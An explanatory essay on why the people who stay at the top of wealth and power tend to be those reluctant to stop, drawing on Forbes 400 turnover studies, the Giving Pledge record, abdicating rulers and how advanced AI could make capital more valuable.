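If enough owners who are willing to stop accumulating wealth and power do so, those left at the top will seem unable to stop, even if most people who succeed in business can.

### One founder in ten

Imagine 1,000 founders with $1 million each. A hundred of them will never stop building their businesses. The other 900 are more easily satisfied, and each time their fortunes grow tenfold, half of those still in business sell their companies and give most of the money away. Everyone who stays in business does equally well.

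After three stages, the remaining founders have $1 billion each. They include all 100 never-stoppers but only about 113 of the others, so never-stoppers have gone from 10% of the group to 47%, even though no one has become greedier. After five stages, when the remaining founders have $100 billion each, never-stoppers make up 78%.

| Stage | Fortune | Never-stoppers left | Others left | Never-stoppers' share | Their share if only 10% of the others stop at each stage |
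| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 million | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | 450 | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | $100 million | 100 | 225 | 31% | 12% |
| 3 | $1 billion | 100 | 113 | 47% | 13% |
| 4 | $10 billion | 100 | 56 | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | $100 billion | 100 | 28 | 78% | 16% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds of never-stoppers to others start at 1 to 9 and double at each stage because half of the others leave, reaching 32 to 9 after five stages. In general, if each of the others stops with probability q at every stage, the odds after n stages are the starting odds times (1/(1 − q))<sup>n</sup>. A trait that is very rare at first can therefore end up shared by most of those who remain. If only one founder in a hundred never stopped, such people would be 24% of those left after five stages and 91% after ten. The same rule applies to any trait that keeps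 people in a group, such as thrift in an economy where people live off capital.

Bad luck doesn't change these shares if it affects everyone equally. If half of all companies also failed at each stage, about 13 never-stoppers and 14 others would reach $1 billion, and the never-stoppers' share would still be 47%. The stopping rate matters far more, as the last column of the table shows. The 50% in this example is only an illustration.

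### Stopping without leaving the list

Founders in the model are no longer observed once they stop working, but real founders can stop working and stay on the Forbes list, as Buffett has.

Someone who only stops working may still eventually fall behind, because the fortune needed to rank among the richest keeps growing. *It Now Takes $4.4B To Make the Forbes 400* (2026) reports that the smallest fortune on Forbes's annual list of the 400 richest Americans rose from $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion in a year. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) estimates that the minimum was $75 million in 1982, when the list began. It has since risen by about 9.7% a year. The founder in the earlier example retires at 50 with $10 billion, earns 5% and spends $50 million a year. If the minimum kept rising at the same rate, this founder would drop off the list at about 68, with almost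 $23 billion.

Missing the list of the 400 richest people doesn't mean someone has decided they have enough money, either. *من هم "الفقراء" الذين لم يدخلوا قائمة أغنى 400 شخص* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم, reports that a record 590 American billionaires, including Oprah Winfrey and Taylor Swift, didn't make the 2026 ranking.

Giving up control takes effect much faster than giving away wealth. A founder who swaps ten-vote shares for one-vote shares may leave the group of people who control large companies that same day, but stay on the rich list for life. So people who control large companies are probably selected more strongly for wanting control than people on rich lists are for wanting wealth.

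### How fast the names change

Most of the people on the first Forbes 400 are no longer on the list. Arnott and colleagues found that 34 of the people on the 1982 list were still there in 2014, and only 24 had appeared every year in between. Counting descendants, 69 of the original families still had a member on the list. All three authors work in investment management and were arguing against the economist Thomas Piketty, who had warned that inherited fortunes would keep growing. But other researchers get similar figures. In the working paper *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016, revised 2019), Gomez found that fewer than 10% of the households on the 1983 list were still on it in 2017. Zheng (2021) reports that about 10% of members drop off each year.

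Arnott and colleagues' counts don't show what they conclude, that "idlers" don't stay on the list for long and only continuing achievement keeps anyone there. The average member in 1982 was 62, so most would have died by 2014 however hard they worked.

The counts suggest that some people are much more likely to stay on the list than others. If every member had the same 10% chance of leaving each year and nobody came back, about 14 of the original 400 would have been left after 32 years. The actual number was 34. We would expect this if the list gradually filled up with people who don't stop accumulating wealth, but the ones who lasted may also have been younger or richer to begin with.

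Turnover also means that the total wealth on a list of the richest people can grow even when its original members lose money. Suppose a list has two places, held by people with $10 billion and $8 billion. The second person loses $2 billion, and a newcomer whose fortune has grown from $5 billion to $9 billion takes the second place. The list's total has risen from $18 billion to $19 billion, although the combined wealth of its original members has fallen to $16 billion.

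In *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, Gomez (2023) separated the effect of selection from the growth of fortunes already at the top and from changes due to deaths and population growth. Using the Forbes 400, he attributed about half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality to newcomers replacing people whose fortunes shrank or grew more slowly, rather than to the same people getting richer. In his earlier working paper, he showed that the size of this effect depends mainly on how much luck varies among the rich. It adds roughly ½(ζ − 1)ν² a year to the top group's share of national wealth, where ν is the spread of yearly growth rates among rich households and ζ is lower when wealth at the top is more concentrated. With his estimates of 27% for ν and 1.5 for ζ, this comes to about 2% a year.

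This replacement has slowed, however. Gomez estimated that it added 3.2% a year to the top share in the 1980s but only 1.5% in the 2010s. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, tracked families instead of individuals from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to above 0.7 after 2010. With fewer people leaving the list, selection has less effect on who is on it.

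Turnover at the top was also high in the past. Kalsi and Ward (2025), in *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, linked US census records from 1850 to 1940 and found that most of the extremely wealthy dropped out of the top within their lifetimes. Within ten years, 85% of the top 0.1% and 72% of the top 1% had left their group. Because the census recorded the value of people's property only at the beginning and end of this period, Kalsi and Ward also counted live-in servants as a sign of wealth for the decades from 1900 on. Of the households that had several servants, 71% no longer did ten years later.

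These figures may be too high. If researchers mistake one John Smith for another, a rich man can seem to have lost everything. The property records also cover the Civil War and the Great Depression. But even in the calmer 1850s, about 45% of the top 0.1% fell out of the top 1%. In a modern survey that Kalsi and Ward used as a check, 70% of the top 1% in 2011 were outside it in 2021, although that sample was small. The top 1% is also a far larger and less wealthy group than the Forbes 400, so its turnover is weak evidence about billionaires.

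### Leaving without deciding to stop

The reasons people leave the Forbes list matter for the selection model. Some die. George Lucas, who created Star Wars, dropped off the list in 1983 because of a divorce settlement and returned in 1996. Gordon Getty, who had topped the list for two years, fell to 15th in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Forbes 400* (1985). His fortune fell from $4.1 billion to $950 million after he agreed to divide the family oil trust with his relatives.

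Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, studied all 1,488 people who appeared on the list between 1982 and 2013. They point out that members who neither die nor give their money away leave because their companies' shares fall, because other people's fortunes grow faster, or both. When the average fortune on the list grew by an extra 1%, the risk of dropping off rose by about 2%. And 286 people dropped off, returned and dropped off again, so most of them had presumably not decided to stop accumulating wealth.

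None of these studies counts how many people left by choice, but applying the model to the list shows how much that number matters. Suppose 10% of members are never-stoppers. If 1% of the others chose to leave each year, never-stoppers would make up 13% of those left after 30 years. If 5% chose to leave each year, they would account for nearly half of all departures, and the never-stoppers' share would reach 34%.

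So voluntary exits from the Forbes 400 probably can't turn it into a list of people who never stop accumulating wealth. Most of the selection would have to happen earlier, when a founder can sell a company for $20 million and live comfortably on the money. People who stop then are hard to count, except for the few who were already famous, and studies of the Forbes 400 miss them because they never reach the list.

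### Why heirs last longer

Among people of the same age and wealth, in the same industry and with equally old fortunes, Korom and colleagues found that heirs had about a 40% lower risk of falling off the list in any given year than those who built their own fortunes. If drive kept people on the list, we might expect those who built their fortunes to stay on it longer.

This result depends on the adjustments. In the raw counts, 22% of self-made members never dropped off, compared with 19% of heirs. But these counts favor the self-made, who generally joined later and so had less time to drop off; their share of the list rose from 42% in 1982 to 67% in 2013. The adjustment for the age of the fortune may favor heirs, because older fortunes were generally more likely to drop off and heirs tend to have older ones. For fortunes about 39 years old, the difference between heirs and the self-made disappeared.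 The finding isn't strong evidence that inheriting makes a fortune safer, but it also doesn't support the idea that the most driven people stay on the list longest.

Heirs also slipped down the ranking by about three places a year relative to the self-made, who were more likely both to rise and to drop off the list completely. We would expect roughly this pattern if many heirs simply hold on to what they have. Korom and colleagues suggest that professional managers, tax planning and continued control of the family company protect inherited fortunes, although they can't test this with their data. Some heirs are more active, such as Edgar Bronfman Sr., who spent 28 years on the list and took his family's liquor company into the oil business.

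Large families can still lose their places on the list. The du Pont fortune put 30 people on it in 1982, and by 1998 none of the family was left. But an heir who stays on it for decades has at least not sold the company and given the proceeds away. Staying on the list may therefore be better evidence that someone is reluctant to give up wealth than that they want more of it.

### Selection for luck and risk-taking

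Willingness to take risks, like drive, becomes more common toward the top. Suppose 1,000 founders have $100 million each and are equally driven to make more. Nine hundred invest cautiously and double their money in ten years. The other 100 bet everything on ventures with a 10% chance of multiplying their money by 20 and a 90% chance of losing it all. The gamblers also double their money on average, but about ten end up with $2 billion and the rest with nothing, so everyone with more than $1 billion is a gambler who got lucky.

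The wealthiest people in Norway seem to have concentrated their money in this way. Hubmer and colleagues traced the top 0.1% of households aged 50 to 54 back over 26 years. These households averaged about $54 million and had kept around 90% of their assets in shares, nearly all of it in private businesses. In their twenties, they already averaged about $3 million, and around a quarter of them were in the top 0.1% of their age group. Within the group, the quarter who started with the least earned 18% a year on their shares, compared with 8.5% for the quarter who started with the most.

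Studying only people who became wealthy makes high returns seem more typical than they were, because people who made the same bets and lost aren't in the group. Hubmer and colleagues call this survivorship bias, and they also followed young households forward from their starting wealth. Those who began in the top 0.1% still earned higher returns than others and saved up to 80% of their income, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

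Luck can also weaken selection for drive. If a group of fortunes started out equal, with Gomez's spread of 27% a year and luck that is independent from one year to the next, about one in six would be more than 2.3 times the median after ten years. Over the same period, a founder who stays and earns 10% a year instead of 5% ends up with only 1.6 times as much.

We can combine the two by changing the model so that stopping only slows a fortune's growth from 10% a year to 5%. One founder in ten still never stops, and luck varies as Gomez measured, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. After ten years, about 3.7% of the never-stoppers will have reached a level of wealth that only 1% of the slower group have reached, and they will make up 29% of the people at that level. At a level that only one in 10,000 of the slower group reach, never-stoppers make up 45%. Selection for drive is weaker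 than in the first version of the model, but still strongest at the very top.

### Human nature and the people in power

In the original model, 78% of the people with $100 billion would never stop, compared with only 10% of all founders. A journalist who interviewed only the people with $100 billion might wrongly conclude that people are insatiable, or that success makes them so. To find out what successful people are like in general, researchers would have to follow founders from the start, including those who sold early or failed.

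To predict what people with $100 billion will do next, though, the figure to use is 78%, not 10%. Surveys and experiments with ordinary people have the opposite weakness to interviews with billionaires. In one experiment on control, 27% of participants would pay to have someone else choose for them. Such people are probably much rarer among founders who have kept their ten-vote shares for 20 years.

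Being at the top may also change people. Millionaires' ideas of how much they need seem to grow with their fortunes, so some founders who would once have stopped at $10 million may no longer want to at $10 billion. Whether selection or the position itself made the people now in power reluctant to let go hardly matters for predicting what they will do, but it does matter for predicting how their replacements will behave. A different route to the top could bring in people who are less reluctant, but if the position causes the reluctance, they would probably develop it too.

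A forecast also depends on which trait selection has favored. Founders who got to the top by taking large risks might let an unproven AI system run part of the company sooner than a cautious manager would. Founders who got there by turning down every offer to sell would probably insist on being able to overrule the system.

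## People who retired, gave their money away or left power

Most founders who sell early drop out of public view, but some people stepped back after reaching the very top. Not all of them gave up both wealth and power. Warren Buffett left his job but kept most of his fortune, and George Washington left the presidency but remained one of the richest men in his country.

### What the donors gave up

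Carnegie broke his youthful promise to retire early, but in 1901, at 65, he sold his steel company and left the business. Gordon's *The Transience of American Wealth* puts his fortune at that time at about $475 million. By the time he died in 1919, he had given away more than 90% of it, partly to build thousands of public libraries. He had publicly committed himself to giving in an 1889 essay in which he called it a disgrace to die rich.

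Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune during his lifetime and lived modestly, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a report from a research center that wants tighter rules on billionaires' giving.

Yvon Chouinard gave away his clothing company, Patagonia, in 2022. The voting shares went to a trust that his family helps to guide, so the family kept some control of the company. The rest of the shares went to a nonprofit that spends the company's profits on protecting the environment.

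MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion and still has about $40 billion, according to *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler, 2026), so she has given away about 39% of the combined amount. She got her Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos. She didn't run the company, so she could give them away without losing a job or authority over anyone.

Some founders give up the work and the control but keep the money. Markus Persson, who created the game Minecraft, left his studio in 2014 when he and his partners sold it to Microsoft for $2.5 billion.

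Buffett gave up his posts late and in stages. He stepped down as chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway at 95 and as chair nearly nine months later, on 18 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Warren Buffett steps down as Berkshire chairman, replaced by his son Howard* (2026). "Father Time always wins," he wrote to shareholders, as quoted in Ma's *Warren Buffett abruptly steps down as Berkshire chair as 'Father Time' wins* (2026). He kept a seat on the board. He had about $160 billion when he died on 1 December, Gerut reports in *The Oracle of Omaha, Warren Buffett, passes away at 96* (2026). He had already given away at least $66 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Warren Buffett, Legendary Investor and Philanthropist, Dies at 96* (2026).

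Buffett became much richer while he was giving, partly because of how he gave. In 2006 he set aside shares worth $36 billion, 83% of his wealth at the time. Each year he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of the set-aside shares that remained. If the share price rises by more than about 5.3% a year, the remaining shares gain more value than he gives away. At 9% a year, he would have 36% of the original shares after 20 years, but they would be worth twice as much as all of them were at the start.

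Giving in yearly installments also let Buffett change his mind. In June 2026 he broke from his lifetime pledge to the Gates Foundation (Lake 2026, *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*). His three children will now distribute the remaining money. Fowler gives their deadline as the end of 2034, which would require them to give away about $20 billion a year even if the money earned nothing in the meantime.

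In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett promised more than 99% of his wealth to charity and added that his family would "give up nothing we need or want". We would expect this, because his fortune was far larger than what his family would spend on itself. His gifts therefore don't show whether he would have given up something he did want, such as his job.

Bill Gates stopped running Microsoft in 2000. In May 2025 he said he would give 99% of his Microsoft stock to his foundation over 20 years and then close the foundation. Collins and colleagues report that the stock was worth $107 billion and that the foundation already had $75 billion. The foundation plans to give out $9 billion to $10 billion a year, or roughly $25 million a day. That is more than twice the daily sum in Carroll's example, but a foundation can spend much more than a household could.

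Even this probably won't be enough, because, as Collins and colleagues point out, the money will keep growing while the foundation spends it. If the combined $182 billion earned 5% a year, the foundation would have to pay out about $14.6 billion a year to spend everything by 2045. If it paid out $10 billion a year, it would still have about $150 billion left. That amount would be enough only if the return were about 0.9% or less.

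The table compares these people on the four senses of stopping.

| | Left the job | Fortune stopped growing | Gave wealth away | Gave up control of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie | Yes, at 65 | Yes | More than 90% | Yes |
| Feeney | Yes | Yes | All $8 billion | Yes |
| Chouinard | Had already left daily management | Yes | The whole company | Partly, since his family helps to guide the trust |
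| Scott | Didn't run Amazon | Unclear | $26 billion, about 39% | Had none to give up |
| Buffett | Yes, at 95 | No, it more than doubled after 2010 | $66 billion, about 29%, and most of the rest at death | Only in his last months |
| Gates | Yes, from 2000 | Not yet | Has promised nearly all by 2045 | Yes |

### The record of the Giving Pledge

Buffett, Gates and Melinda French Gates tried to make such giving normal. In 2010 they launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people and families from 30 countries have signed, according to The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The promise isn't legally binding, and nobody at the Pledge checks how much signers have given.

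Collins and colleagues counted 256 signers of the Giving Pledge by July 2025, including 57 American individuals, couples and families who had joined in the first year. Of those 57, 32 were still billionaires. The combined wealth of those 32 had risen by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, and only three had become poorer. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's fortune had grown by more than 4,000%.

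A rise of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, close to the 9.7% annual rise in the minimum for the Forbes 400. (Collins and colleagues give almost 19%, apparently because they divided the total by 15 without compounding.) So the remaining billionaires' fortunes grew about as fast as if they had never signed.

But that comparison has survivorship bias because it includes only signers who were still billionaires. Another 11 of the original group no longer were, seven of them largely because they had given so much away.

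Collins and colleagues found that only one couple among the 32 signers, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away at least half of their wealth. The Arnolds had given about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left. The group as a whole had given 17.8%. To calculate these percentages, they divided each signer's total gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's current wealth.

That formula understates the share given by people who gave early. Suppose a signer with $10 billion gave away half in 2010, and the other half grew at the group's average rate. By 2025 the remaining half would be worth about $19 billion, and the formula would put the signer's giving at 21%. The data are also incomplete, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, since many donors keep their gifts private. A living signer who has given little hasn't broken the promise, because they can still fulfill it through their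 will.

The signers who have died are therefore a better test. Of 22 Americans, eight had given away at least half of their wealth, counting bequests, and Feeney was the only one who had given it all away while alive. On average, they had given away 43%. Some estates were still unsettled, so the final figures may be higher. Still, most had not yet met the target they chose for themselves, so we shouldn't count a pledge as a gift.

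People can give away most of their wealth without promising to. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the investor George Soros, who never signed the Giving Pledge, has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, who did.

### How a foundation separates money from decisions

Collins and colleagues estimate that the original signers had given $206 billion in total, and that 80% of it ($164 billion) went to private foundations, mostly ones the signers or their relatives controlled. These foundations then pass the money on to working charities, sometimes over many decades.

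A donor who moves shares into a foundation can't take them back for personal use. But the donor and family members can sit on the board, which chooses the causes, the staff, the investments and the pace of giving. Carnegie was president of his largest foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, until he died. US law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. A foundation that earns 5% a year can do this forever, so the donor's great-grandchildren could still be deciding who gets the money.

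Many foundations pay out faster than that. In 2023, the foundations of the living original signers had a median payout rate of 9.2%. At that rate, a foundation earning 5% a year would lose half its assets in about 15 years, while one earning 9% would hardly shrink.

Donors can also keep influence through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor legally gives up the money but recommends grants, which the charity usually approves. The charity doesn't have to reveal who its donors are. Collins and colleagues think Scott and Musk have relied on these funds even more than earlier signers did. Some donors instead use an ordinary private company, which can make grants and invest for profit.

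A foundation is less useful for keeping control of a business. US tax law generally limits how much of one company a foundation and its insiders can own together, so a foundation often has to sell part of a large stake within a few years. A founder who wants to keep control of the company has to rely on the shares they don't give away.

A large gift to one's own foundation is good evidence that the donor doesn't love money for itself, but weak evidence that they don't love control. The donor gives up the right to spend the money on themselves, which was worth almost nothing to them, gets tax relief and public gratitude in return, and still decides how the money is used. Donors give up more when they set a closing date for the foundation, as the Gates Foundation has, because nobody can direct the money once it has all been spent.

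Sincere donors may have good reasons to keep making those decisions themselves. A foundation can hire experts and learn from its mistakes, and there may not be enough good charities ready to absorb $100 billion in a year. Buffett wrote in 2025 that he had considered grand philanthropic plans early on but that they "did not prove feasible". A donor who only wants to do good and one who enjoys having universities court them might both set up a foundation and pay out slowly. If they found a charity that clearly did the work better, the donor who only wants to do good would presumably hand over the money, while the other would keep delaying.

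### Departures and new promises

More than a hundred people or families joined the Giving Pledge in its first five years, but only four joined in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal, told the New York Times that he had encouraged signers to withdraw, and that most of those he talked to had at least expressed regret about signing. He also recalled urging Musk to retract his pledge, warning him that the money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates.

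Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase withdrew from the Giving Pledge in 2024, and Ellison has "amended" his commitment so that he can fund for-profit efforts, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. The economist Tyler Cowen called the retreat good news in a March 2026 column. The Pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, responded to the criticism by saying that many signers had already met their commitments.

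Billionaires who leave the Pledge may still plan to give their money away. Thiel warned Musk about who would choose the recipients, and Ellison wanted to fund his own research institute, so both objections were about control over the gift. Pledge members choose their own causes, but some may feel that membership commits them to a style of giving they dislike. Giving by the wealthiest American donors hasn't collapsed. Angelo reports that they gave $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 but much less than the $38.9 billion they gave in 2021. Scott gave $7.2 billion of the 2025 total. Buffett's children would need to give nearly as much each year as all of these donors combined.

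The largest new promise came in January 2026, when the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Sataua (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledge came to about $79 billion when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October, based on stakes worth about $99 billion at the latest private price. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and says their timing and recipients are uncertain. Sataua reports no payments so far.

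The founders' wealth has since jumped. Jack Clark, one of the seven, had about $23.3 billion after the company's shares began trading (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). If all of that is company stock and he gives away 80% of it, he will keep about $4.7 billion. He could therefore keep his promise and still be richer than when he made it, since Fortune reported in January that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion.

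The founders would also keep their votes after making the gifts. Under the structure in the filing, they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through one special share. Each founder has a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company went public. A founder who gave away 80% of those shares would still have ten times the required amount. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits the founders' control whether or not they donate. So even if they fulfill the pledge, that won't show whether they can give up control.

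Musk and Zuckerberg, who also head AI companies, have signed the Giving Pledge, and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined in 2024. Signers promise to give away most of their wealth before or at death, so it is too early to say whether these three will do so.

### Rulers who walked away

The most famous rulers to give up power kept their wealth. Sulla seized Rome by force and became dictator in 82 BC, with no fixed limit on his term. He had thousands of opponents killed, rewrote the constitution and then resigned. He retired to the country and died of natural causes in 78 BC. Many people hated him, but he had settled his veterans on land across Italy, which gave them a strong reason to protect him.

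The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305, after about 20 years in power, and made his co-emperor Maximian abdicate on the same day. Diocletian moved to a palace on the Adriatic coast, where he is said to have grown cabbages, and refused when colleagues asked him to return to power. Maximian tried to take power back and was dead by 310. Both men had left under the same arrangement, so Maximian probably tried to return because he wanted to rule more than Diocletian did. Retirement also left Diocletian unable to protect his daughter. When one of the new emperors sent her into exile, Diocletian pleaded for her without success.

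Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Netherlands and the Holy Roman Empire, handed over his lands in 1555 and 1556. He was 55 when he began and badly ill with gout. He gave most of his territories to his son Philip and the Empire to his brother Ferdinand. He then moved to a house beside a Spanish monastery, where he continued to send Philip advice. He died in 1558.

Washington gave up command of the army in 1783, when he might have used it to take power, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Unlike the other three, he handed power to a successor whom voters and electors had chosen. Gordon estimates that Washington was worth $530,000 when he died two years later, which made him one of the two richest Americans Gordon names from that time.

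### Why a ruler who is tired of ruling may stay

Most rulers have more to fear from stepping down than a billionaire does. In *Which Way Out?* (2008), Goemans recorded what happened to 2,130 leaders in the first year after they lost power. The leaders came from 164 countries and held power between 1919 and 2003. He counted an exit as regular if it followed the country's rules or customs, as with a retirement, a term limit or a lost election. Irregular exits were mostly coups, revolts and assassinations.

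| Fate within a year | Regular exit | Irregular exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile | 8% for exile, prison and death together | 41% |
| Prison | | 22% |
| Death | | 18% |

The danger also varies by region. In sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War, 23% of rulers who lost power went into exile, about 8% went to prison and 5% were killed, according to Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016).

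The rulers who leave by the rules are mostly those who could expect to be safe afterwards, so the 8% figure may not apply to a dictator with many enemies, and retiring before somebody overthrows him may not make him safer. Suppose an old dictator hates the job and expects to live another ten years. If he stays and has a 3% chance of being overthrown each year, he has about a 26% chance of being overthrown before he dies. At Goemans's rates, that means about a 21% chance of exile, prison or death.

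A leader who faced the usual 8% risk from retiring would be safer leaving. If his successors would probably want revenge, and that raised the risk to 40%, he would be safer staying until he died. He might then put up with ten more years of a job he hates, and an observer would probably conclude that he loved power.

The same fear can affect what rulers do while in office. Goemans argues in earlier work that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realized they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards. Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make peaceful concessions when losing office would harm them less.

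Some rulers may give up power if they can leave safely. Krcmaric (2018) recounts in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti moved to the French Riviera. He also contrasts two dictators who faced advancing rebels. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and lived out his life comfortably in Saudi Arabia, while Muammar Gaddafi stayed in Libya in 2011 and fought to the death, although several countries had offered him refuge. Some commentators thought Gaddafi feared an international trial, which would have made those offers less safe than Amin's exile, but he may also have preferred to die as a ruler.

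Outgoing rulers can also protect themselves by writing the rules their successors will follow. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, studied moves to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who left their own constitution in force were less likely to be severely punished. Sulla had tried something similar, but other politicians undid much of his constitution within about a decade of his death.

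Fear explains much less about why founders stay in charge of their companies. An American founder who resigns normally keeps their shares, house and freedom. Some business owners do have reason to fear leaving, such as one whose successor might uncover fraud, or a tycoon in a country where the government protects only people who are still useful to it. But most founders who leave lose only the job and the control that goes with it, so staying is better evidence that they want those things than it would be for a dictator.

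### What the people who stopped had in common

Nearly all of these people could leave safely. Carnegie and Buffett risked nothing by retiring, Sulla had his veterans to protect him, and Charles V left his lands to close relatives. But safety alone can't make someone leave, because almost every American billionaire has it. Rulers who have a choice may rarely leave without it.

Several also had a successor they trusted. Buffett had worked with Abel for years before making him chief executive, and he left the role of chairman to his son. Washington trusted the procedure for choosing a successor more than any particular person. A successor mattered less to people who sold their companies. Carnegie didn't have to find someone who would run his steel company as he would have, because finding someone to run it became the buyers' responsibility.

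Many of them also had another project to move to. Carnegie had his libraries, Gates had global health and Chouinard had the environment. They often brought the same energy to the new work and usually had a good deal of control over it, so they are less of an exception than they first appear. Someone with Carnegie's drive may find it much easier to move to a new project than to have none. Diocletian, if the story about the cabbages is true, is a rarer example of someone who left without one.

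Public promises have the weakest record. Carnegie and Feeney both made one and kept it, but many Giving Pledge signers have died without giving away half their wealth. Soros gave away most of his fortune without signing the pledge, and Sulla resigned without having promised to. A promise may still help by making it embarrassing to back out. But people who sign are probably more willing to give in the first place, so even if every signer had kept the pledge, that wouldn't show that signing changed what they did.

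Age may matter as much as any of these. Buffett left his job at 95 and Charles V was seriously ill when he abdicated, so their examples show that people can give up their positions near the end of their lives, but don't show that either man would have done so at 50.

We can't establish why people give up wealth or power from a handful of famous cases, especially when we remember those people because they stopped. If nine in ten people who stop have a trusted successor, we can't tell whether that matters unless we know how many of those who carry on have one. A better study would start with everyone who could leave safely and had a capable successor, then count how many left.

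## Why the prospect of advanced AI makes capital worth more now

A founder thinking of retiring or giving away a fortune may have a new reason to wait. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. If they succeed, and robots can do the physical work, money will buy things it can't buy today, and people without money will find it much harder to get any. Both changes would make capital more valuable to those who already own it. Capital here means assets used to produce other things, such as factories, software and data centers, and the money to pay for them.

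### What money can't buy yet

Rich people can buy an office tower more easily than they can buy excellent work. Jeff Bezos was already a billionaire when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. Elon Musk founded SpaceX two years later with much less money of his own, and SpaceX went on to dominate the industry. SpaceX later had outside investors and government contracts, so the comparison isn't clean, but Bezos's head start and larger fortune didn't get him the better company.

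Non-experts can't easily tell which engineers are the best. The best are also rare, and many care so much about a particular problem, or about running their own company, that they can't be hired at any salary. AGI would remove most of these obstacles. Once one AI system was a first-rate researcher, its owner could run thousands of copies, and they would work on whatever the customer chose, within the limits their developers set. Customers might still struggle to judge which system was best, but they could switch systems in a day.

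If everyone with money can rent the same AI to do research, though, it gives none of them an advantage over the others. The advantage would then go to people who own whatever is still scarce, such as chips, electricity or well-located land. So capital as a whole could become more valuable while many individual fortunes shrink.

AGI would also stop people from getting rich by working, which is the usual way for those who don't start rich. A founder who gives away $10 billion today could, in principle, build another company. If machines did everything better and more cheaply, the founder could not rebuild that fortune by working. Even someone who fully intends to give might therefore put it off. A donor who wants to influence how AI develops has the opposite incentive, because that money has to be spent before AGI arrives.

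### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Piketty warned in 2013 that because the rich save more than others and earn higher returns, inequality tends to keep rising until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this will probably be true in the future, even though it wasn't in the past.

In the past, production required both capital and labor. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital, or the reverse. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

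In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to (K/L)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>, where K is capital, L is labor and σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so adding capital reduces its owners' share of income. The table shows the effect of doubling capital, with technology and the number of workers unchanged, in an economy where capital initially earns a third of all income.

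| Elasticity of substitution | Earnings per machine | Total income of capital owners | Wages | Capital's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −64% | −28% | +44% | 20% |
| 2 | −20% | +61% | +14% | 41% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | No change | +100% | No change | 50% |

In the first row, the owners have twice as many machines but less income. Each owner still has a reason to accumulate, because one person's saving hardly changes the return on machines, though most of the benefit goes to workers.

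The evidence indicates that the economy has historically been close to that row. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, found that capital doesn't easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40% for a very long time, although it recently reached 44% in one large part of the US economy.

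### When machines no longer need workers

If robots can build, run and repair other robots, more capital no longer requires more workers. The economy moves toward the bottom row of the table, and as machines multiply, nearly all income goes to their owners.

Income would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

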